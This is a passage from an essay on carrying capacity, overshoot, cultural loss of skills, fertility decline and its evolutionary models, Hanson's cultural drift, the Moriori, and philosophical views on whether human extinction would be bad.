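This feedback is not automatic. People with large brains lived for more than 100,000 years without comparable growth. Richerson and colleagues suggest that the climate of the last ice age changed too fast for farming to develop, and that small populations kept losing their more complicated tools. They admit that the period remains puzzling.

Biologists call it niche construction when organisms change their own environment, as beavers do by building dams. The ecologist Erle Ellis argues that humans do this through culture, by burning, planting, irrigating and trading, and have done so since long before farming. In a 2013 *New York Times* article, he rejected the idea of a natural limit on human numbers, arguing that technology and social organisation have always determined how many people the land supports.

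In *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) agree that culture enlarged the human niche, especially through practices that whole groups use to control their environment. But they think this process favoured groups that were larger and exploited their surroundings more heavily. Looking after the whole planet would probably require worldwide laws and technical systems, which competition between groups doesn't reliably produce.

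Ellis is right that there is no fixed number of people the Earth can support. However, there is still a limit, even though people can move it, and some past increases depended on using up nonrenewable resources.

### Overshoot

A population is in overshoot when it is larger than its environment can support indefinitely. It can survive for a while by living on stocks that took a long time to build up. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, off Alaska, where a thick layer of lichen had grown undisturbed. By 1963 there were about 6,000. They had eaten most of the lichen, which grows back very slowly, and after one severe winter only 42 were left.

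Rees (2023) argues in *The Human Ecology of Overshoot* that humans are in a similar position. He says our species evolved to multiply, spread and consume whatever is available, and that hunger and disease held it back until science and fossil fuels weakened those checks. He concludes that a major "population correction" is inevitable, and expects it this century. In another paper, Rees (2023) recommends planned economic contraction and a population of around two billion. One difficulty for his argument is that the world's population growth rate has more than halved since the late 1960s while food supplies per person have risen, whereas the reindeer did not start having fewer calves when food was plentiful.

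Rees and Mathis Wackernagel also developed the ecological footprint, which measures the area needed to supply what people use and absorb some of their waste. Recent estimates put humanity's footprint at more than 1.7 Earths. In 2013 Linus Blomqvist, Ellis and several colleagues objected that almost all of the excess over one Earth is hypothetical forest that would be needed to absorb carbon dioxide. If people got their energy without emitting carbon, most of the measured excess would disappear.

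Rees and Wackernagel replied that the accounts leave out other damage. For example, the accounts compare each year's harvest with what the fields yielded that year, so cropland can never appear to be in overshoot, even if its soil is washing away. Both objections seem correct. The figure of 1.7 Earths mainly reflects carbon emissions, but the apparent balance on farmland is no evidence that farming can continue as it is.

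### The earth as a battery

Schramski, Gattie and Brown (2015) base their warning in *Human domination of the biosphere* on thermodynamics. They compare the Earth to a battery that plants charged slowly with sunlight and that people are now discharging quickly. By their estimate, living things held about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon 2,000 years ago and hold about 550 billion today, mostly in forests. They put the average person's energy use at about 2,370 watts, roughly 24 times what a human body needs.

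They also propose an index:

Ω = P / (B × N)

P is the energy stored in living plants, B is the food energy one person needs each year, and N is the number of people. Ω is therefore how many years the world's plants could feed everyone if every plant were edible. Ω fell from 67,000 years in AD 1 to 1,029 years in 2000. Schramski and colleagues think even the 2000 figure is far too high, because most plants are not edible and people use energy for much more than food.

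Most of the fall in Ω comes from population growth. If people had not destroyed any plants, the index would still have fallen to about 1,900 years. Ω is also a poor measure of how much time is left, because people mainly eat what grows each year. By the paper's figures, feeding everyone in 2000 took only about 1% of the energy that plants stored that year. This percentage makes the spare capacity look larger than it is, since people already divert about 40% of plant growth on land to their own purposes. But because plants regrow, their stock need not run out like a battery.

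Recent measurements are also less alarming. In 2021 Liang Xu and colleagues estimated from satellite data and other records that the carbon in living plants on land had risen slightly since 2000, because growth more than made up for clearing, fires and other losses. But that total can hide serious damage, such as the loss of old tropical forests.

The laws of thermodynamics require a continuous supply of energy, but the Sun supplies several thousand times as much as people use. Those laws therefore set no deadline for civilisation, although Schramski and colleagues say that thermodynamics makes their conclusion indisputable. Any deadline depends on how fast people use up particular stocks and how fast they find replacements.

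### Whether substitutes arrive in time

A hypothetical village of 150 people has fields that feed only 100. It makes up the difference from a granary that starts with 1,000 rations, each enough to feed one person for a year. If the fields never improve, the granary is empty after 20 years. If yields rise by 1% a year, it runs out in the 29th year, when the fields still feed only 132 people. If yields rise by 2% a year, the fields can feed everyone after 21 years, and the granary is still more than 40% full.

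A visitor in the tenth year would find everyone well fed in all three cases. To know what will happen, the visitor would have to measure the granary and predict future yields. Richerson and Boyd think disputes about limits to growth depend on a similar comparison. Most economists assume that technology can stay ahead of depletion forever, whereas many environmentalists expect that people will also have to limit their numbers and consumption. In 1972 Boyd showed how much the assumption about technology matters to a forecast. The results of *World Dynamics*, a famous computer model that predicted collapse, could change completely if the model allowed for technological progress.

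Past successes partly support the optimists. Coal replaced scarce firewood, and synthetic fertiliser replaced dwindling deposits of natural nitrates. But people who ran out of something essential and found no substitute are less likely to have left a record. A substitute can also cause a new problem, as coal did.

The prospects also differ by resource. The air contains effectively unlimited nitrogen. Factories mostly use fossil fuels to convert it into fertilizer, but they could use hydrogen made from water and electricity at a higher cost. Nothing can replace phosphorus, which every plant needs, but using it does not destroy it, so people could recover more from sewage and manure. Nobody knows how to replace the services of a whole rainforest.

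The evidence on energy has become more favourable to the optimists since 2015. Schramski and colleagues doubted that renewable energy could replace fossil fuels, partly because making solar panels requires fossil fuels. Panels have since become much cheaper, and a typical one generates the energy used to make it within a year or two and lasts for decades. But fossil fuels still supply around four-fifths of the world's energy.

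Richerson and Boyd helped develop the theory of how culture raises carrying capacity, but they suspect that industrial nitrogen and the fossil fuels used to make it may have created a population "overhang" that no plausible amount of research could sustain. They call this an intuition and add that their intuitions are unreliable.

### Losing skills

Even if no resource runs out, every generation has to learn the skills that support it and the lessons Klotz mentions about avoiding catastrophe.

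In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled how a small population might lose its skills. In each generation, learners try to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than their model, but a few do better through luck or insight. A larger group has more learners, so its best learner is likely to be better. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

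where α is how much skill a typical learner fails to copy, β is how much learners vary, and N is the number of people who learn from one another. Suppose a skill has an α of 9 and a β of 1. In a population of 100,000 it improves by about 3.1 in each generation, but in a population of 4,000 it declines by about 0.13. The break-even point is about 4,550 people. For a simpler skill with an α of 6, it is only about 230, so a population of 4,000 would keep its simple skills and lose its complicated ones.

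Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. When Europeans arrived, a few thousand people lived in Tasmania and a few hundred thousand on the mainland, and the Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and ate fish with scales, but had largely stopped both by about 3,000 years ago. Henrich thinks they had too few people to maintain the necessary skills.

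Other researchers doubt this explanation. In 2006 the anthropologist Dwight Read argued that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on the risks of their environment than on the size of their population, and that Tasmanian tools suited local conditions. People there may have stopped fishing because seals and shellfish provided more food for the effort. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues questioned the model's assumption that people can identify and copy the most skilled person, and argued that the archaeological record shows no consistent link between population size and cultural complexity.

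Defenders of the model can point to Oceania, where Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found that islands with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complicated ones. Experiments also give some support. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people design virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, and larger groups were better at preserving the complicated net design.

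The Inughuit of north-west Greenland are a clearer case than the Tasmanians. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older people, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks, fish spears or bows. The group went without all three for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them again. Kayaks were still useful, since people took them up as soon as someone could show them how.

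The Tasmanian evidence is therefore too ambiguous to show that small numbers caused the loss, but skills can certainly disappear when too few people pass them on. Losing skills need not endanger survival, since Tasmanians lived with simple tools for thousands of years, until British colonisation in the 19th century killed most of them.

A large population can also lose a skill if only a few people practise it. The United States had about 300 million people in 2009, when government auditors reported that it had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads. Its makers had kept few records, and nearly all of them had retired or left. Relearning the process took years and cost tens of millions of dollars.

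### Anthropocene traps

Practices that raise carrying capacity can also become hard to give up. In biology, an animal is in an evolutionary trap when behaviour that used to help it becomes harmful because its environment has changed. *Evolution and sustainability*, the introduction to a collection of papers on the subject, gives the example of seabirds that eat floating plastic.

Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of the polycrisis*, ask whether humanity is caught in similar traps in the Anthropocene, the proposed name for the period in which people have transformed the planet. They identify 14, including overshoot, the pursuit of growth for its own sake, short-termism, and infrastructure that commits people to fossil fuels. They judge that 12 of the 14 may have reached an advanced stage, where they are hard to reverse, and that 45% of the interactions between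 traps make them worse, while only 3% help.

One of the traps is simplification, as when farmers replace many crops with a few productive ones. Potatoes let Ireland's land feed more people, which helped the population grow to more than 8 million by the 1840s. They also increased the number who would starve if one crop failed, because about a third of the population depended heavily on them. When a new blight destroyed the potato crop from 1845 onwards, about a million people died, partly because the British government did far too little to help.

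The percentages come from experts' judgments in a mapping exercise, so they don't measure how close humanity is to disaster. People have also escaped some traps. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though whole industries relied on them. The protocol is the kind of worldwide rule that Waring and colleagues think a crowded planet needs, but manufacturers found substitutes fairly quickly.

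### What "sustained" can mean

About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and much of that land would flood if people stopped maintaining the dikes and pumps that keep it dry. The land has depended on this maintenance for centuries, during which the Dutch population has grown many times over. That dependence does not mean the land is about to flood, though it is not permanently safe.

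In the same way, culture can keep a population far above the ecological equilibrium for foragers for as long as people keep farming, trading and teaching. The gap shows how much people would lose if those activities stopped. How likely they are to stop depends instead on stocks, substitutes, institutions and the number of people who know what to do.

The speed of any failure also matters. If fertiliser factories closed tomorrow, harvests would fall within a year or two and many people could starve. If the factories became harder to supply over a century, falling birth rates could shrink the population to a size that other methods could feed, without anyone dying early.

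## Whether culture can keep birth rates low

Birth rates have fallen furthest in countries where food is plentiful. Demographers usually measure them by the total fertility rate, the average number of children women would have if the birth rates at each age in a given year lasted throughout their lives. Where few children die, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. In 2024 the United Nations estimated the world's rate at 2.25, down from about 5 in the 1960s, with more than half of all countries below 2.1. South Korea's rate was 0.75 in 2024. If that continued, each generation would be little more than a third the size of the last.

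Populations with low birth rates are far from genetic equilibrium, since most people in them could raise more children than they do. Whether culture can keep birth rates low is disputed, because people who want large families leave more descendants than people who don't.

### Why low fertility is a puzzle

The demographic transition is the change from high birth and death rates to low ones. It began in Europe and has spread to almost every part of the world over the past 200 years. Other animals usually have more young when food is abundant, but people began having fewer as they became richer.

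*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) reviews the evolutionary explanations. Some psychologists think people evolved to want sex and status, not a particular number of children, and that contraception now lets them have sex without having children. But modern contraceptives can't be the whole explanation. *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics* (Alvergne and Stevens, 2021) points out that Europe's fertility decline began about two centuries before the contraceptive pill went on sale. Couples relied on older methods, such as withdrawal.

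Another explanation is that parents have fewer children in order to invest more in each. In an economy that rewards education, one well-schooled child may do better than three badly schooled ones. This could be a good way to leave descendants, but only if the well-schooled children had enough extra children of their own to make up the difference. Colleran finds no evidence that they do. Investing in fewer children may make them richer, but in one American study by Hillard Kaplan and colleagues, the number of grandchildren rose almost in proportion to the number of children.

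### Prestige, relatives and peers

Cultural explanations start from the fact that people learn how to live from many others besides their parents. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd argued that success in a modern society often conflicts with parenthood. Prominent positions, such as running a company, are scarce, and the years of study and work needed to reach them are also the best years for having children, so the people who reach them tend to have small families. If others copy the habits of successful people, they may also copy their small families, or the long education and late marriage that lead to them.

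A teacher with one child may influence hundreds of pupils, so the teacher's way of life can spread further than that of a farmer who has eight children and mostly influences only them.

Lesley Newson and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, the kin influence hypothesis. Relatives, unlike friends and colleagues, have an evolutionary interest in one another's children. In a village where most conversations are between relatives, people hear a lot of encouragement to have children. When people move away for school and work, they hear less of it, and beliefs that discourage large families can build up, such as the belief that each child needs its own bedroom. That belief would stop a couple with a three-bedroom house from having a third child.

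Newson, Postmes and colleagues (2006), in *Influences on Communication about Reproduction*, tested one step of this argument. They asked 379 women to read a story in which a childless woman asks for advice about whether to have a baby, and randomly assigned them to reply as either her mother or an older friend. Those replying as the mother were more likely to favour whatever choice would help the younger woman reproduce successfully, including waiting when her situation was difficult. The participants were volunteers responding to an imaginary case, so the experiment supports the idea that kinship affects advice but can't show that such advice caused birth rates to fall.

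Evidence from real families is less favourable. Alvergne and Stevens report that women in Tanzania who had more contact with their mother's relatives, and women in Thailand who had wider family ties, were more likely to use contraception. In the Gambia, the presence of relatives made no difference. They also say there is no direct causal evidence yet that copying prestigious people spreads contraception. However, studies in rural Poland found that a woman's community and social network predicted her fertility or contraceptive use better than her individual circumstances did. This fits the view that people influence one another, but neighbours also share schools, jobs and house prices, which could also explain the finding.

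Both mechanisms depend on norms passing between people who are not parent and child. Suppose 1,000 people who favour small families raise 700 children who agree with them and win over 600 of their neighbours' children. The next generation has 1,300 people who favour small families, even though the first 1,000 did not replace themselves. Colleran describes several models of this kind. In one, by Yasuo Ihara and Marcus Feldman, parents pass on a taste for education, and schooling exposes their children to teachers who favour small families. In another, by Jeremy Kendal and colleagues, the small-family norm spreads even against strong natural selection, provided peers have enough influence and people don't conform too closely to the existing norm.

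These models also explain some exceptions. The Old Order Amish in the United States restrict their children's schooling and contact with outsiders, and they still have large families, unlike most other Americans.

Changing norms still seem to affect birth rates in rich countries. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that more people are remaining childless, and that short-term changes in incomes and prices can't explain such a widespread decline in fertility. It suggests that parenthood has become less central to what adults want from life, partly because of new norms and economic opportunities. But a norm that spreads by winning over other people's children will eventually stop spreading, because there will be no one left to persuade.

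### The Kolk models

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled what might happen next, distinguishing a person's preference, which comes from their parents, from their lifestyle, which they may copy from anyone. Someone may prefer a small family but never act on that preference because nobody around them lives that way.

In the first model, 80% of people start with a latent preference for a low-fertility lifestyle. At first everyone has a large family, since there are no other examples to follow. Then a few people adopt the low-fertility lifestyle, and others with the latent preference quickly copy them. Fertility falls steeply, as it did in the real demographic transition. But the people who still prefer large families have more children, who inherit that preference. Their share of the population rises every generation until high fertility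 returns.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how fast this could happen. Suppose people with the low-fertility lifestyle multiply by 0.7 each generation, and the 20% who resist it multiply by 1.5. At first, the whole population multiplies by 0.86. The resisters make up 35% of the population after one generation and 53% after two. By then the whole population is multiplying by 1.13, so it is growing again.

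In the second model, people can have several preferences that affect fertility, and new lifestyles keep appearing. A woman who grew up in a large family and was never tempted by a demanding career might be tempted by travel. In the simplified version, suppose that after two generations a new lifestyle attracts 80% of those who resisted the old one. Only 11% of people now resist both, and the population shrinks again, to 0.79 times its previous size. Low fertility can last if something like this happens every few generations. Farmers similarly need to keep getting new insecticides, because each one leaves resistant insects to breed.

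The two results depend on different assumptions. In the first model, children inherit their parents' preferences faithfully and there is only one tempting lifestyle. In the second, children inherit preferences less faithfully and people keep inventing new tempting lifestyles. Both models assume that the high-fertility lifestyle keeps fertility above replacement.

It's hard to say which view is closer to the truth. The last century gave adults plenty of new ways to spend their time and money besides raising children. But whatever makes some people resist one lifestyle may also make them resist the next. Someone who loves looking after small children may have little interest in either travel or a career, and a community that bans television can also ban whatever comes after it.

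### A minority that doubles

A small group that keeps growing can eventually reverse a population's decline. Suppose that in a population of 1,000, a minority of 10 doubles every generation while the majority of 990 shrinks by 30%, and every child stays in the group they were born into. After four generations, the minority has grown to 160 and the majority has shrunk to 238, for a total of 398, about 40% of the original population. From then on, the minority's growth outweighs the majority's decline, and by the seventh generation there are more people than at the start.

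The result changes if some of the minority's children leave and live like everyone else. The table assumes that nobody joins the minority from outside.

| Generation | Total if all children stay | Total if 80% stay | Total if 40% stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 525 | 520 | 510 |
| 4 | 398 | 331 | 262 |
| 7 | 1,362 | 469 | 99 |
| 9 | 5,160 | 1,032 | 53 |

If 80% stay, the minority multiplies by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 each generation. The population still recovers, but it falls lower first and takes longer. If only 40% stay, the minority multiplies by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and shrinks, even though its members have twice as many children as they need to replace themselves. The minority grows only if its growth factor times the share of its children who stay is greater than one.

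Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, derive this condition and a more complicated one for cases where people also join from outside. In their example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average and low-fertility women have 0.33. Daughters of high-fertility mothers have an 80% chance of having high fertility too, and daughters of low-fertility mothers have a 25% chance of switching to high fertility. About three quarters of the population end up in the high-fertility group, but the total still shrinks by about 1.3% each generation because too many daughters of high-fertility mothers switch to low fertility.

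### How closely children follow their parents

Researchers have compared the family sizes of parents and children for more than a century. They usually report a correlation, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if one predicts the other perfectly.

Before the demographic transition, the correlation between parents' and children's family sizes was often close to zero. Murphy (2013), in *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, cites a correlation of 0.02 for 10,931 pairs of English mothers and daughters between the 16th and 19th centuries. The correlation is usually higher in later populations. Murphy compared surveys from 28 developed countries and found positive correlations in all of them, though they seem to have stopped rising.

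A very large French survey gives similar results. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* (Beaujouan and Solaz, 2019) covers people born between 1922 and 1966, who were old enough to have had all or nearly all of their children. The correlation between the size of the family they grew up in and the number of children they had was about 0.17 for women and 0.13 for men. A correlation of 0.17 means that the size of the family women grew up in accounts for only about 3% of the variation in how many children they have.

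Children might resemble their parents because of their genes or their upbringing. To separate the two, researchers compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half. This lets them estimate heritability, the proportion of variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. In Danish twins, the heritability of women's fertility was close to zero before the transition and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during it.

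When nearly everyone married and few people limited their families, a strong desire for children made little difference to how many a woman had. Once people could choose, the same desire had more effect, so heritability could change without new genes appearing. Heritability describes a population in a particular environment, and it can change again when the environment does.

### Whether selection will bring growth back

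Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, used such estimates to revise the United Nations' projections. The UN's model assumed that fertility in countries that had completed the transition would fluctuate around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this with an equation that animal breeders use to predict how fast a trait will change under selection:

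change in fertility per generation = h² × (θ − f)

Here h² is heritability, f is the average number of children per family, and θ is the number of children in the average child's family. θ is larger than f because a larger family contributes more children to the average. If one family has one child and another has three, the average family has two children. But three of the four children live in the family of three, so the average child's family has 2.5.

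Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results if births occur independently at a constant average rate. In that case, θ is always one more than f. They set heritability at 0.3, so fertility in their model rises by 0.3 children per generation, whatever its starting level. Europe's fertility rate would reach 2.46 by the end of the century, compared with 1.83 in the UN's model, and world population would reach 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion.

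They present this as an alternative forecast and accept that cultural changes could speed up or slow down the rise. So far birth rates have fallen instead. In their model the world's fertility rate falls to 2.21 by the last years of this century, but it had almost reached that level by 2024. Europe's rate has fallen to about 1.4.

Arenberg and colleagues object that the equation has no term for how many children people want. In it, each generation's fertility depends only on the previous generation's, so fertility in these countries must keep rising, although it has fallen over the past half-century. They also think it is a mistake to assume that a group with higher fertility than its neighbours will stay above replacement. They studied 48 mostly developing countries, which have about 60% of the world's births. In all but two, women born in the late 1980s had fewer children by the age of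 30 than women born in the early 1950s. When they divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence, fertility had fallen in every group.

Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but completed family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. Fewer Americans now describe themselves as religious, which suggests that many children of religious parents do not stay religious.

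Arenberg and colleagues make the stronger case about the next century. Changes like those of the last fifty years can easily outweigh a force that adds 0.3 children per generation. But Arenberg and colleagues claim only that growth isn't guaranteed, and they acknowledge that some group may yet meet the condition for growth.

The Amish number about 400,000, and their population doubles roughly every 20 years even after losing those who leave. If 85% of Amish children stay, the group will keep growing unless its families average fewer than about 2.4 children. It is harder to say whether a group can have enough children, and keep enough of them, to continue growing for ten generations or more, as it goes from a small sect to a large part of the world's population.

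### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks low fertility is a symptom of a larger problem. In Overcoming Bias' *Our Big Oops*, a post on his blog, he argues that cultural evolution has stopped correcting its mistakes. He gives the name "cultural drift" to change in shared norms that selection between cultures is too weak to correct, and expects much of it to be maladaptive. Whether this happens depends on four parameters:

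- **Variety**: Three centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of fairly independent peasant cultures. Hanson thinks these merged into a few hundred national cultures and then into a single one, which the world's elites share.
- **Selection pressure**: War, famine and disease used to destroy cultures that went wrong, and their neighbours replaced them. Today cultures hardly ever die.
- **Environmental change**: World population once took about a thousand years to double, so old customs went on fitting their circumstances. The world economy now doubles in less than 20 years.
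- **Internal drift**: Most peasants resisted changes to their customs. Modern societies admire activists who change them, mostly for reasons that have nothing to do with survival.

Cultural variety matters because it limits the damage from any single mistake. Suppose each culture has a 10% chance per century of adopting a norm that would ruin it. Among 1,000 independent cultures, about 100 will adopt such a norm in a century, and their neighbours can replace them. A single world culture has a 65% chance of adopting one within a thousand years, and no other culture could replace it.

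Hanson thinks cultural evolution still improves technology and business quickly, because a firm can try a new machine by itself and others can copy it if it works. Norms about marriage, status or schooling are harder to test because people who depart from them face social penalties. He thinks these norms may change at random, or may return to the habits of foragers, which farming societies had suppressed. He suggests that a return to forager habits is why people now have more leisure, travel and democracy, and less war, religion and fertility.

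Hanson expects world population and the economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop. Insular groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews), would then replace everyone else within a few centuries. If the 400,000 Amish kept doubling every 20 years, as they do now, they would number more than 6.5 billion after 280 years. He thinks the descendants of these groups would eventually become rich and peaceful and form a new world culture, which would drift in turn.

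He compares this with the rise of Christianity in the Roman Empire, when the number of Christians also doubled about every 20 years. But much of that growth came from conversion, and the Amish attract very few converts. The Amish also rely on the surrounding society for markets, hospitals and protection from attack, which might not be there if they replaced that society. Haredi fertility in Israel is already falling, from about 7.5 children per woman in the early 2000s to about 6.4 around 2020, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, though it is still far above replacement.

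Hanson's claims about other norms are much harder to test. He lists mental illness, drug addiction, excessive regulation and overspending on medicine as possible signs of drift, but he does not show that any of them lowers long-run survival or reproduction. Even birth rates vary within the world culture he describes. Israel is a rich country with close ties to Europe and America, but its women have almost three children each on average.

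### Adaptive does not mean better

Many of the changes that Hanson classes as drift count as improvements under any of the usual theories of well-being. Leisure and peace, for example, make most lives better. If they also lower a society's chance of lasting, then persistence and flourishing conflict, and calling the changes maladaptive doesn't settle which should take priority.

Hanson anticipates this reply. He says that people may not care whether their behaviour is adaptive, but maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who hopes to achieve something through their descendants needs those descendants to exist. This is a good argument for people who have that hope. But values can also spread between unrelated people, as the small-family norm did, so a teacher with no children may influence the next century more than a parent of eight.

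His remedies show how much harm adaptation could do. He considers breaking the world into isolated societies, which would slow innovation, and reviving poverty, war and disease, which he agrees would do severe harm. He also mentions human-level artificial intelligence, which he expects to earn only subsistence wages. It would add to selection only if it developed its own cultures. If survival matters because it allows good lives to continue, protecting it by making lives much worse makes little sense.

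Deliberate reform may be able to correct some of the norms that selection between cultures used to eliminate. In China, women with unbound feet once found it very hard to marry, so no family could safely abandon footbinding alone. Reformers set up societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The political scientist Gerry Mackie reports that in one district south of Beijing, the proportion of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to almost none by 1919. Hanson thinks shared norms of this kind are the hardest to correct, but people corrected this one within a generation, without any culture dying out.

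Fertility has been harder to change on purpose. Hungary spends an unusually large share of its national income on support for families. Its fertility rate rose from about 1.25 in 2010 to about 1.6 in 2021, but fell below 1.4 by 2024. South Korea has spent more than 200 billion dollars since 2006 trying to raise its birth rate, which is still one of the lowest in the world. A norm may also be harder to reverse when individuals benefit from it. Many people are glad to have small families, whereas footbinding hurt the girls who underwent it.

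There is at least time to try other approaches. If world population peaked at 10 billion and then shrank by a factor of 0.7 every 30 years, it would take almost 200 years to fall to 1 billion, its level in 1800. Reformers also do not need to succeed in every country, because if one country found a popular way to combine parenthood with other goals, the others could copy it.

### The Moriori

Outsiders can end such experiments, however well a society suits its own members. The Moriori, a Polynesian people, settled the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of mainland New Zealand, some 500 years ago or earlier. According to Te Ara, the New Zealand government's encyclopedia, an ancestor named Nunuku-whenua forbade them to kill one another. Men could settle a quarrel by fighting with staves, but they had to stop once anyone drew blood. Jared Diamond adds in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997)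 that they castrated some male infants to keep their numbers down, so their restraint also did harm. The peace lasted for centuries on small islands where a long war could have been disastrous.

In 1835 about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived on a European ship, armed with guns. Wars on the mainland had driven them from their land. The Moriori met to decide what to do, and some argued that Nunuku's law should not apply to invaders. In *Moriori* (1989), the historian Michael King writes that two chiefs, Tapata and Torea, replied that the law was a moral duty, not a means of survival to be changed when conditions changed. The Moriori decided to offer peace and a share of the islands. The invaders killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest. Te Ara records that 1,561 Moriori died between 1835 and 1863, many of them from introduced diseases, and that only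 101 were left in 1862.

The Moriori are the strongest kind of case for Hanson's view that selection between cultures matters. Their ban on killing suited an isolated people but left them almost defenceless against armed newcomers. The case is weaker evidence about low birth rates, because the Moriori outnumbered the invaders by nearly two to one, and having more children would not have given them guns or made them willing to kill.

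The fate of the Moriori is a serious problem for the view that a society need only be good to live in, because their restraint protected good lives only while nobody else could reach them. Still, winning did not make the conquerors' way of life better, just as selection does not make a trait good.

The Moriori survived, although New Zealand schoolbooks long taught that they had died out. About 1,000 people identified as Moriori in the 2018 census. In a settlement that became law in 2021, the Crown apologised for failing to end their enslavement sooner and for helping to spread the belief that they were extinct. Moriori today have revived parts of their language and still honour Nunuku's law.

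## Whether human survival has value apart from good lives

When the chiefs Tapata and Torea put Nunuku's law ahead of their people's safety, they accepted that survival can require too great a sacrifice. Most philosophers who write about human extinction agree, but they disagree among themselves about whether humanity's survival has value beyond the good lives it makes possible.

People who think human survival has no value apart from good lives can still regard extinction as the worst of disasters. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, describes how Derek Parfit compared a catastrophe that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. Parfit thought that losing the last 1% would be far worse than losing the first 99%, because it would also prevent all the good that their descendants might have had.

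### If only the lives matter

In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) uses the term "welfare aggregation view" for the claim that humanity's future is worth exactly as much as the lives in it. On this view, survival has only instrumental value, and we calculate the future's worth by adding up the well-being of everyone who will ever live, counting a life as negative if it is worse than nothing for the person who has it.

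A bad enough future would therefore be worse than extinction. Suppose 60% of future people would have lives worth 2 and the other 40% lives worth −4. The average is −0.4, so the total is negative however many people there are. Extinction would be better, even though most future people would have good lives.

The result also depends on whose lives count. Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, includes animals. If most farmed chickens have lives worse than nothing, their numbers could weigh heavily against human survival. Humans have also reduced the number of wild animals, which is a loss if those animals' lives are good and a benefit if they are bad. Two people who accept the welfare aggregation view could therefore disagree about human extinction because they disagree about whether wild animals have good lives.

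### Whether happy people make the world better

The welfare aggregation view assumes that each additional good life improves the world. Many people, however, believe there is a strong reason not to have a child who would certainly be miserable, but a child's future happiness does not seem to them to be a reason to have it. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. It implies that adding a bad life makes the world worse, while adding a good life makes it neither better nor worse.

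The philosopher Nils Holtug argued that the asymmetry favours extinction. Some future people would surely be miserable, and if the happiness of all the others doesn't count, nothing outweighs their misery. Mogensen thinks this argument fails, and uses an example with three possible outcomes to show why. The numbers in the example stand for how well each person's whole life goes.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
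|---|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| Two modest lives added | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| A bad and a good life added | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Adding the bad and the good life seems better than adding two modest ones, because Cleo gains 4 and Ben loses only 2. If leaving Ann on her own were better than adding the bad and the good life, it would also be better than adding the two modest ones. The asymmetry rules that out, because both modest lives are worth living. So leaving Ann on her own is not better than adding a bad life together with a good one. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because adding a good life can cancel out something bad.

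On the asymmetry, adding a person can also cancel out a benefit to someone else. Suppose that adding Ben, with a life worth 1, would raise Ann from 5 to 6. It would be better if both had 5, since they would be equal and their total would be higher. But on the asymmetry, adding Ben at 5 is no improvement on leaving Ann alone at 5. Adding Ben at 1 therefore can't be an improvement either, although Ann gains and nobody loses. Anyone who accepts the asymmetry will find it hard to say that survival is better than extinction, even if survival has other advantages.

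Other theories do let an additional life improve the world, but only if it is good enough. Critical-level theories subtract a fixed amount from the value of each life. If that amount is 2, a life worth 1 counts as −1, so a long future of such lives would be worse than extinction. According to average utilitarianism, a future is good if it raises the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. A future of good lives could therefore make things worse if those lives were slightly less good than earlier ones. But Mogensen points out that most past creatures were wild animals, whose lives may have been worse than nothing on average. If so, even a future of mildly bad lives could raise the average, which most specialists would consider an objection to the theory.

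Equality can count against survival too. If we measure inequality by adding up the gaps between people, more births usually mean more inequality. One person at 10 and another at 20 have a gap of 10. Adding 998 more people at 20 raises the total to 9,990, but it lowers the Gini coefficient, which adjusts for population size, from about 0.17 to 0.0005. The argument from equality therefore depends on the measure, and hardly anyone thinks equality is all that matters.

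### Benatar's case for extinction

David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm, so it would be better if there were no more people. He wants people to stop having children, but does not want anyone killed. His main argument is that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to benefit from it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone exists to miss out on it. He concludes that never existing has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage.

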